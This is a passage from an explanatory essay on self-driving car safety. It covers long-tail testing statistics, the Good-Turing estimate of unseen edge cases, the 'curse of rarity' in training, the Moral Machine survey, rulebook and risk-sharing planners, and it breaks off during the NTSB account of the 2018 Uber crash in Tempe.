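The formula also treats dangerous events as independent. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that all the cars in a fleet have the same software defects, and that the events that expose those defects often arrive together. Their examples include blizzards, wildfires, the change to daylight saving time and Halloween costumes. A fleet could drive 275 million miles between the start of November and the end of September without meeting a Halloween crowd. Every car would then meet one on the same evening, before engineers had time to fix anything.

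### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Finding and fixing faults might still make cars safer, even if the company can't prove it. How much safer depends on how many kinds of fault there are.

Suppose two fleets of cars each meet one dangerous surprise every 1,000 miles. The first fleet meets only ten kinds of surprise, each once per 10,000 miles. The second meets a million kinds, each once per billion miles. If engineers fix ten kinds in each fleet, they eliminate all of the first fleet's surprises but only 0.001% of the second's, so the second fleet still meets one about every 1,000 miles.

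More testing helps the million-kind fleet very slowly. Suppose engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time they see it. A kind that occurs r times per mile has a chance of e^(−r × N) of staying hidden through N miles of testing, so with K kinds the remaining danger is

surprises per mile after testing = K × r × e^(−r × N)

| Miles tested | Surprises left per million miles, ten kinds | Surprises left per million miles, a million kinds |
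| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 368 | 999.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 999.9 |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 999 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 368 |

The million-kind fleet needs a billion miles to make the progress that the ten-kind fleet makes in 10,000.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the slides for the NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave the example of cars that meet one unsafe surprise per million miles and testers who drive them for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers see every kind about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the testers see only 1% of the kinds. Fixing that 1% lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

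Koopman (2018) argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a heavy tail, another name for the long tail, could prevent self-driving cars from becoming acceptably safe if developers only drove them and fixed the failures they found. The cars would also need to recognize unfamiliar situations and stay safe while uncertain.

Koopman had not measured how heavy the tail was, and the NASA slide puts a question mark after its description of the real world as a heavy-tailed distribution. Real roads probably fall between the two fleets, with some common kinds of surprise and many rare ones. Koopman (2020), in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems. If so, a fleet that begins with one surprise per 1,000 miles could reach one per 10,000 by fixing the common kinds. After that, each fix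 would prevent very few surprises. A company could therefore see rapid progress for years and easily mistake it for being nearly done.

Simulation lets a company test a car over a billion miles cheaply, but somebody has to decide what to put in the simulator. Koopman describes a self-driving test car that had trouble with kangaroos in Australia because it estimated an animal's distance by assuming the animal's feet were on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the problem. If engineers fix a car until it passes every simulated test, they still know only that it is free of the faults those tests can find.

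### Estimating what nobody has seen

The fleet with ten kinds of surprise and the fleet with a million have the same failure rate at first, so a company that counts only failures can't tell which one it has. It can learn more by recording how often the same surprise recurs. Koopman proposed measuring progress by the rate at which new edge cases appear, and statisticians have a well-established way to estimate that rate.

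Raw frequencies don't work for estimating the probability of unseen items. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains why with an urn of coloured balls. If someone estimates each colour's probability from its share of the balls drawn so far, the estimates add up to one, which leaves no probability for colours that have not been drawn.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a better estimate while working on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Good published it in 1953:

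chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

This works because each observation can be set aside in turn and compared with the rest. It is new relative to the rest only if its kind appears once in the whole sample. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often one more observation will be of a new kind.

The algebra gives the same result. If a kind has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in n observations is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

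average estimate = sum over all kinds of p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

average true chance of a new kind = sum over all kinds of p × (1 − p)^n

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to one for a rare kind.

Suppose a test fleet records 20 surprises in 200,000 miles. Seven are delivery vans blocking the lane, five are clouds of steam from manholes and three are hand-held stop signs. The other five are a mattress, a horse, a fallen cable, a carnival float and a man carrying a mirror, each seen once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. The fleet meets a surprise every 10,000 miles, so it should meet a new kind about every 40,000 miles.

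The estimate is very different for the two imaginary fleets. After 100,000 miles, each has had about 100 surprises. In the ten-kind fleet, each kind has turned up about ten times and almost certainly none has turned up just once, so the estimate is about 0%. In the million-kind fleet, nearly all 100 surprises are different, so the estimate is close to 100%, and its company would already know that fixing faults one at a time was hopeless.

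The estimate is rough when there are few observations. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.61 ÷ n, where n is the number of observations. That is a typical error of about 17 percentage points for 20 observations and less than 2 points for 2,000.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. If they counted the mattress, the horse and the cable as three examples of an obstacle in the lane, only two kinds would have appeared once and the estimate would fall from 25% to 10%. The coarser sorting is reasonable if the car can respond to all three the same way, but engineers could also use it to make an unfinished system look finished. Like the RAND calculation, the estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it does not apply to a new city.

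A long period without new edge cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Koopman considers a company that drives a million miles without finding one and decides that further driving isn't worth the cost. By the same formula that gave 275 million miles, the company can be 95% confident only that new kinds of edge case arise less often than once per 334,000 miles. If one in a hundred of them were fatal, there could still be a death every 33 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

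Researchers have applied the estimate to other learned systems. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses it to help explain why language models produce false statements. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations that a system has encountered too few times to handle reliably. This extension is useful because one encounter with a horse may not be enough for a self-driving car to learn how to respond to horses.

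### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument concerns surprises that testers never see. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, then both at the University of Michigan, argued that a network has trouble learning from dangerous events even when they are in the data, because ordinary driving makes up so much more of it.

Engineers train a neural network on batches of examples. For each example, they calculate how the network's parameters should change to improve its score, then average these changes over the batch and adjust the parameters accordingly. The average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should change.

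Suppose one scene in a million is dangerous. A dangerous scene always contributes +1 to the update of a given parameter, which would make the car safer, while an ordinary scene contributes +1 or −1 at random. In a batch of a million scenes, the one dangerous scene contributes +1. The ordinary scenes mostly cancel, but their sum is still typically about 1,000 in one direction or the other. The useful signal is a thousand times smaller than the noise, so the parameter moves almost at random.

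Averaging over more scenes helps slowly. The signal grows in proportion to the number of scenes and the noise in proportion to the square root of that number, so the two become equal at a trillion scenes. If engineers could discard the ordinary scenes, they would lose the noise and keep the signal.

Liu and Feng proved a general version. Let Y be the change that one example suggests, with average μ, and let ρ be the share of examples that are dangerous. Let I be 1 for a dangerous example and 0 for an ordinary one. They assume that ordinary examples cancel out on average, so the dangerous ones alone still give the correct average μ. They also assume that the suggested changes are about as large in dangerous scenes as in ordinary ones. Then

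Var(Y × I) = E[Y² × I] − μ² = ρ × E[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ × (E[Y²] − μ²) = ρ × Var(Y)

where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how widely values scatter. Turned around, this means that training on all the data has a variance at least 1 ÷ ρ times as large as training on the dangerous events alone. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times larger.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), a later version, describes this growth as exponential. It is exponential only because the paper measures rarity on a logarithmic scale, where one in a thousand counts as 3 and one in a million as 6. In ordinary probability, halving the share of dangerous events doubles the ratio. The assumptions are also idealised. A network learns from ordinary scenes to stay in its lane and stop at red lights, so those scenes cancel out only with respect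 to what it still has to learn about danger. Liu and Feng say the assumptions mainly simplify the mathematics and need not hold exactly.

Liu and Feng report that examples of dangerous situations in driving data are often outnumbered by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars get safer, because they get into fewer dangerous situations and produce fewer examples to learn from. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* describes a related signal-to-noise problem in learning from recorded human driving.

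Discarding the ordinary data is hard because someone has to decide which events are informative. Liu and Feng point out that a network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn which actions prevent a crash. Even a recording of a crash may begin with a long, uninformative stretch of ordinary driving.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Liu, Feng and their colleagues applied the idea to safety testing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, to train a model that controls the vehicles around a self-driving car. The model makes those vehicles behave dangerously, for example by cutting in, so that the car's weaknesses show up sooner. It can learn nothing from most moments in traffic, because no manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle could cause a crash. Their method, dense deep reinforcement learning, uses safety measures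 to pick out the critical moments and trains the model only on those.

Liu and Feng report that the variance of the training signal fell dramatically, both in theory and in experiments. The number of examples needed for a given precision falls in proportion to the variance, so learning is faster. In the idealised case where one moment in a million is critical, the theorem gives a speed-up of at least a million, though this is a mathematical ratio for training and not a measured saving in test miles.

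Testers who deliberately provoke dangerous events must also correct their results for it. The usual method is importance sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that this method weights each test result to reflect how likely the scenario is in normal operation. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once per 100,000 miles in real traffic and once per 100 miles in the test. Each test crash that follows a cut-in then counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Five such crashes in 10,000 test miles would imply one per 2 million miles on the road.

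The correction becomes unreliable in scenes where many vehicles make many choices, because the weights can vary so much that a few results dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this restricts many existing methods to short scenes with few moving objects.

Dense reinforcement learning is most useful for finding rare combinations of familiar things. A model that controls surrounding vehicles can produce dangerous combinations of braking, merging and turning that no engineer thought of. But a mattress or a flooded road will appear only if someone has put one in the simulator, so the method does not solve the kangaroo problem.

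### Rarity or the shape of the tail

Liu and Feng complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without defining it. In the 2024 version, they write that whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail is "not essential". They think the important points are that the events are rare and occur in an environment with a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users.

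Learning can be hard even without a long tail. If there were only ten kinds of dangerous event and each occurred once per 100 million miles, the variance problem would still make it hard for a network trained on ordinary driving to learn from them.

But the theorem does not resolve Koopman's question. The ten-kind and million-kind fleets meet surprises equally often, so ρ and the theorem's bound on the variance are the same for both. Yet testing and fixing eliminates the surprises in the ten-kind fleet and barely reduces them in the million-kind fleet. Liu and Feng's formula does not include the number of kinds. A company deciding whether another hundred million miles of testing would help needs to know the shape of the distribution.

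The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that a large number of variables can combine in many ways, that each combination can cause a different problem, and that patching one problem doesn't fix the others. On this account, the complexity that Liu and Feng emphasise produces Koopman's long list of surprises.

The disagreement matters most for the choice of remedy. If the main difficulty is a weak training signal, a company should collect or generate more dangerous events and concentrate training on them, the first of three approaches that Liu and Feng recommend. If the main difficulty is the number of different surprises, this helps only as far as learning about one surprise carries over to others. In the example of the fleet that faces a million kinds of surprise, fixing ten kinds removed 0.001% of the surprises because each fix worked on only one kind. If each fix also worked on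 a thousand related kinds, ten fixes would remove about 1%, and a few thousand would remove nearly all of them.

Koopman agrees that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but doubts that it would be enough. Liu and Feng are more hopeful. Their second approach is to improve models' ability to generalise and reason, and they point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. Their third is to make dangerous situations less frequent, by combining learned driving with formal safety rules or by giving cars information from roadside sensors.

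## Why the written ethical rules failed, 2018 to 2023

The German commission prohibited choosing victims by age or gender, but its members could not agree on what a car should do when it can save only some of the people in danger. One way to fill such gaps was to ask the public, as researchers had been doing since June 2016 with the Moral Machine, the online survey in which visitors decided whom a driverless car should hit. By the time the results came out in 2018, critics were arguing that the survey had asked the wrong question.

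### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each participant saw a car in an unavoidable accident and clicked on whichever of two outcomes they preferred. In one example, a car with failed brakes can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

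The survey varied nine factors. Six described the possible victims: their number, age, sex, fitness, social status, and whether they were people or pets. The others were whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which came from a pool of about 26 million. That left fewer than two answers per dilemma on average, so Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor affected the answers overall:

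effect of a factor = chance of sparing characters with a feature − chance of sparing characters with the opposite feature

Both chances are averages over all the other factors. For age, the effect was 0.49. Respondents spared exactly one group in each dilemma, so those who had to choose between young and old spared the young about 75% of the time.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the weaker preferences in descending order, starting with sparing people who obey the law and people of high status.

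Countries differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the strength of preferences on a scale from 0 (the weakest in any ranked country) to 1 (the strongest). For saving more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Respondents in Japan may still have preferred to save more people, since a zero means only that their preference was the weakest.

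The survey results supported the German rule that puts people before animals but clashed with the rule against distinguishing by age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain itself when a car kills one, but they did not conclude that governments should follow the survey. They also acknowledged that their respondents had chosen to take part and might not represent their countries.

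Some of the same researchers then helped propose a voting system that would use the survey data to make a car's decisions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objected that this turns a description of what people prefer into a claim about what a car ought to do. The 26 million dilemmas also cover only one kind of accident, with different combinations of 20 characters, so none of them would help a car that meets a road worker holding a stop sign.

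A car has to be able to follow the rules, whether they come from experts or from a vote. There are four main objections to the idea that it can.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) consider it impossible to write an explicit rule for every situation on the road. Human drivers fill the gaps with discretion, for example by edging through a red light to let an ambulance pass.

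Even a simple rule has many exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. A customer who has dropped a spoon can probably go to the front for a clean one. Someone who wants a glass of tap water usually can too, but someone who wants a soda can't, even if serving it takes no longer. Most people can judge these exceptions without ever having seen a list of them.

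But learned systems have the same weakness. Awad, Levine and colleagues point out that a written rule fails when it is too general for an unusual case, and a learned one fails when the exception is very different from anything in the training data. This objection to written rules is therefore a poor reason to prefer learned ones.

Rules can also score outcomes instead of listing commands. Reed and colleagues propose that governments, with advice from citizens, define these scores through "ethical goal functions". A car could then edge through the red light without a special rule for ambulances if it predicted that this would do less harm than blocking the ambulance. This is a good reply to the complaint about lists, but the car still has to predict the outcomes correctly, and somebody still has to decide how to score a delayed ambulance.

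### Rules that conflict

If two sensible rules require opposite actions, someone has to decide which one to follow. That decision takes moral judgement, which the rules were supposed to replace.

nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, had the most developed answer. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a score for how badly an outcome violates some requirement. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. When the order is complete, the planner compares two paths by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ, and lower-ranked rules only break ties.

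Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line and leave plenty of room. The top rule is not to get stuck, which eliminates waiting. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping a safe distance, the car squeezes past. If keeping a safe distance ranks higher, it crosses the line. Censi and colleagues demonstrated both behaviours with their planner.

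A rulebook still requires judgement, but people can exercise it in advance and in public. The ranking of priorities can also be incomplete, so a government could settle those that concern safety and liability and leave the rest to manufacturers. Legislators already make decisions of this kind, so the objection is weaker than it looks.

An experiment with an unavoidable collision shows how much can depend on one priority. Censi and colleagues gave a car's planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The researchers then made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the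 car's fault than collisions caused by someone else. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A company's lawyers might well prefer this ranking, but the people in both vehicles probably would not.

The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with the number of rules. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, which makes 105 pairs that could conflict. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. They planned to sort the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which would settle most of the pairs. Their estimate covers exceptions that the traffic rules already mention, so unforeseen situations would add to it.

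### Facts a car cannot sense

The Moral Machine assumed certainty about both the outcomes and the identity of every character, such as a child, an athlete or an executive. Awad and colleagues admitted that this was technologically unrealistic. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes called it practically impossible for a car to work out instantly which action would do the least harm. Nobody can know how other road users will react or what a particular impact will do to them.

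However, a car does not need most of these facts. The German rules forbid it to use age, gender or health, so it does not matter that its cameras cannot measure them reliably. It can usually distinguish a pedestrian from a lorry and estimate how fast each is moving. It also does not need certainty, because a planner can multiply the harm of a collision by its probability, as Goodall had suggested.

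This reply is convincing for ordinary traffic but much less so for the tail, where the probability itself may be wrong. Suppose a car meets a man in a carnival costume at the roadside and calculates a 1% chance that he will step out, because that is the figure for pedestrians who stand still. If people in carnival crowds actually step out 20% of the time, the car underestimates the expected harm by a factor of 20 and drives too fast, even though it follows its rule correctly.

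### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

The differences between countries in the survey suggest that some dilemmas have no answer that everyone would accept. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if moral relativism is true, an action can be right for members of one culture and wrong for members of another, so a car might have to change its behaviour at a border. If universalism is true, at least one of two cultures that disagree is mistaken, and a manufacturer would still have to find out which.

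The disagreement is easy to exaggerate. When Awad and colleagues split respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, no split reversed any of the nine preferences. People who disagree about whom a car should spare may also still agree on a procedure. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes survey findings that people want a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produces the best result. A designer could program that default without ranking the possible victims.

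But the same review mentions another study in which participants found it more acceptable for the car to save the larger number. Answers seem to depend on how researchers ask the question, so any single survey is a weak basis for a rule. A legislature can still choose a rule that many people dislike, as it does with speed limits. But it can't show that the rule is the correct answer, and a test that scores cars as right or wrong needs correct answers.

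### Whether a test could certify an ethical car

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can make a benchmark for ethics because the correct answers are missing. A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way to score a system's performance on them. The Moral Machine data record opinions, and philosophers construct dilemmas to have no obvious right answer. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral statements can be true at all. If moral statements can't be true, a benchmark has nothing to compare the system's answers with.

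Researchers have continued to use the survey this way. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios and measured how far their preferences on the nine factors were from the human average. A model with a perfect score would favor the young and people of high status, as the public did, and would therefore break the German rule against distinguishing between people by personal features.

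LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that the long tail makes it impossible to benchmark ethics, even if moral truths exist. The real world can present a system with a potentially infinite number of situations, and no data set can include them all. The more widely companies deploy the system, the more likely it is to encounter situations outside the data. A car that responds badly to an unfamiliar situation may kill somebody, whereas a chess program would only lose a game.

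As it stands, the argument that a finite test is worthless when the possible situations are infinite would rule out testing any practical skill. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a tiny fraction of what a new driver will meet, and medical examinations leave out most of the patients a doctor will see. The high stakes do not set ethics apart, because mistakes by drivers and doctors can be fatal too.

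Finite tests work because their results support inferences about cases outside the test. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, by the same formula that gave 275 million miles for road deaths. This holds only if the test cases are a random sample of those the system will encounter, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas are not a sample of what happens on roads.

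A driving examiner also assumes that a person who can handle a roundabout and a parked bus has enough common sense not to drive into wet concrete. Nobody can safely assume this about a learned system. An ethics benchmark is still possible, but the long tail makes a good score weak evidence about rare situations, as it does for benchmarks of braking or pedestrian recognition.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, and say whose values they mean. This suggests a more modest test, in which an inspector could check whether a car obeys the German ban on distinguishing by age without first proving that the ban is morally correct.

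### Trolley cases and ordinary driving

Dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In its best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Several writers thought this was the wrong model for a driverless car.

When the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich joined a Stanford group of automotive engineers, he expected to discuss whose life a car should save, but the engineers were discussing how it should approach a pedestrian crossing. *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* argues that the crossing is the harder problem, because driving faster than walking pace means accepting some risk that a child will run out too late for the car to stop.

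The size of that risk depends on the approach speed, which an engineer chooses. Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². It stops in about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h and about 19 metres from 50 km/h. If a child runs out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 38 km/h. Neither case involves a dilemma, because the engineer made the ethical decision when setting the approach speed. That decision works like a public policy, since every car in the fleet runs the same software.

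Himmelreich also warns against simply copying human drivers. In a Portland study, twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car that learned from those drivers could learn to do the same.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases differ from real crashes in important ways. The bystander at the switch knows exactly what each choice will do and faces no legal liability for it. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that a thought experiment can easily include uncertainty and legal liability. One could ask, for example, whether to pull a switch that has an 80% chance of working.

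Basl and Behrends have a different reason for doubting that trolley cases can determine how a car should behave. Cars rely on machine learning, so training data chosen to influence behaviour in one situation also affect behaviour in others. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how much of the data should consist of unavoidable crashes. Suppose a fleet trained only on ordinary driving has 10 such crashes a year and kills an average of three people in each, for 30 deaths. Adding many crash scenarios to the training data improves the cars' choices and reduces the average to two, but it also makes them slightly worse at ordinary driving, so they have 20 such crashes and kill 40 people. A programmer who wants to save as many lives as possible should then prefer the cars that make worse choices in a dilemma. These numbers are invented, and in practice the extra training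 might do no harm. Still, the example shows that knowing the right choice in one scenario is not enough to decide how to design the whole car.

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) bases a similar argument on a common mathematical model of driving, the partially observable Markov decision process. A car in this model can't observe the true state of the road directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates those probabilities with every new observation. At each step, it chooses the action with the best expected reward over the rest of the trip. A trolley case involves one choice with known results, while the car makes a long series of choices with uncertain results. To learn what to do in a dilemma, the car would also need hundreds or thousands of training examples, and somebody would have to label the right action in each. Roff points out that philosophers have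 not agreed on those labels.

Roff quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin's defence of trolley cases. Lin sees them as stress tests of a designer's assumptions that isolate questions such as whether the number of lives at stake matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. Programmers have time to think about these questions, unlike a driver in an emergency, and Lin holds them more responsible for a bad answer. The philosopher Geoff Keeling has also argued that trolley cases are relevant to the design of automated cars.

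Both sides can be right, because they have different uses for dilemmas in mind. The critics show that engineers should not program or train a car by working through a list of them. Lin would use them to stress-test an existing design, and Gerdes gives a good reason for this in the Stanford interview. A car with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has no rule for unavoidable collisions, but it will do something in one, and the public can reasonably ask what. An engineer who ran nuTonomy's planner through the two-vehicle collision would discover that the liability rule makes the car crash faster, which would be worth knowing even if the situation never occurred on a real road.

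### What carmakers did with the rules

No company appears to have said publicly that its cars rank potential victims by who they are. Gerdes said in 2023 that manufacturers had generally rejected the idea of choosing whom to kill to minimise deaths, and would say that they were programming cars to be safe. Gerdes added that a company that programmed a car to kill one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

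nuTonomy came closest to deploying a moral ranking. Censi and colleagues write that rulebooks are, in outline, how the company's cars work, with human safety at the top. A footnote adds that the examples are simplified and are not the exact specification. It is therefore unclear whether any nuTonomy car on the road ranked collisions by fault.

The written rules failed as instructions for choosing victims, since nobody is known to have used them that way. More limited rules lasted, mostly because they required less of the car.

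Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, for example, requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act does not specify whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting several.

Gerdes developed his own solution, the duty of care, with engineers at Ford. A car normally meets this duty by obeying traffic law. If somebody else breaks the law, for example by running a red light, the car must still do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, "without dragging anybody else into it". The car never compares the likely injuries of different people.

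The duty of care is simpler than the ranking Gerdes and Thornton proposed in 2016, and it can lead to a different result. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car, which can't stop in time, and the next lane has a car whose driver is obeying the law. The 2016 ranking puts avoiding cyclists above avoiding vehicles, so the car swerves into the other vehicle. Under the duty of care, it brakes as hard as possible in its lane and may hit the cyclist. Gerdes argues that the other driver has done nothing wrong and that nobody can be sure the other collision would do less harm. But a cyclist is much more exposed than a person in a car, so the uncertainty will sometimes be small.

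The duty of care also works best when somebody is at fault. Gerdes mentions mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes as other causes of collisions. If a tree falls in front of the car, no road user has created the conflict, so the principle of resolving it with the person responsible gives no guidance. The car is still not allowed to swerve into anyone else, so it brakes and hits the tree. That is defensible, though the passengers bear all the risk.

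### Sharing risk between road users

In Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) kept more of the original ambition in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner distributes risk in all traffic situations and treats a dilemma as an extreme case. For each candidate path, it calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying probability by harm, as Goodall had proposed.

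Harm is scored from 0 to 1 using a statistical model of American crash data. The score depends on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is protected by a vehicle. It ignores age and gender. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. If an 1,800 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second and the two move on together, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.6 metres per second and the car's by about 0.4.

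The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. The limit can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. The planner then gives each remaining path a cost for risk, comfort and progress. The risk cost combines four principles:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk between road users + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B × discount for responsibility

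The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set the importance of each principle, and γ, which is at least 1, reduces the influence of severe but very unlikely harm. The discount lowers the weight of risk to people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never to zero.

Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist on a road with a wall on the far side. In invented units, a close pass gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5. A wide pass, nearer the wall, gives the passenger a risk of 3.5 and the cyclist a risk of 3.

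| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Average risk | Difference | Average + difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close pass | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Wide pass | 3.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

A selfish planner and one that minimises average risk both choose the close pass. If the difference in risk counts as much as the average, and the other two terms are left out, the planner chooses the wide pass.

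Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the car's own risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Other road users faced much less risk with the ethical planner, especially pedestrians and cyclists, although they still faced more than the car because a collision hurts them more.

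The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. On this evidence, the ethical planner shares estimated risk more fairly but has not been shown to reduce injuries to people outside the car.

The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. That principle also brings back the problem of facts a car can't sense. Geisslinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly with one who is fleeing an attacker. The risk to the second pedestrian should not be given less weight, but the two look much the same to a camera. They leave the values of the weights and the maximum risk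 to a future social consensus. The Moral Machine had tried to measure public opinion to inform such a consensus.

Work on such planners continues. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes one that minimises risk from a road user's point of view and can switch between road users. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers want to combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement.

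The Munich planner's main weakness in the long tail is that its risk estimate accounts only for uncertainty about where the road users it has detected will go next. If the sensors miss a person altogether, the planner gives that person no risk score on any path and shares the risk fairly among everyone else.

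## Two crashes that unforeseen circumstances made worse, 2018 and 2023

In crashes in Arizona in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, a car's sensors detected a person, but its software misinterpreted the data. The car then followed instructions that seemed sensible in ordinary traffic but made the outcome worse.

### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road in Tempe. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

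The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. From then on, the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the same two paths |
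| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. With only one position to use, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then stayed the same long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, parallel to the car, rather than walk across the road.

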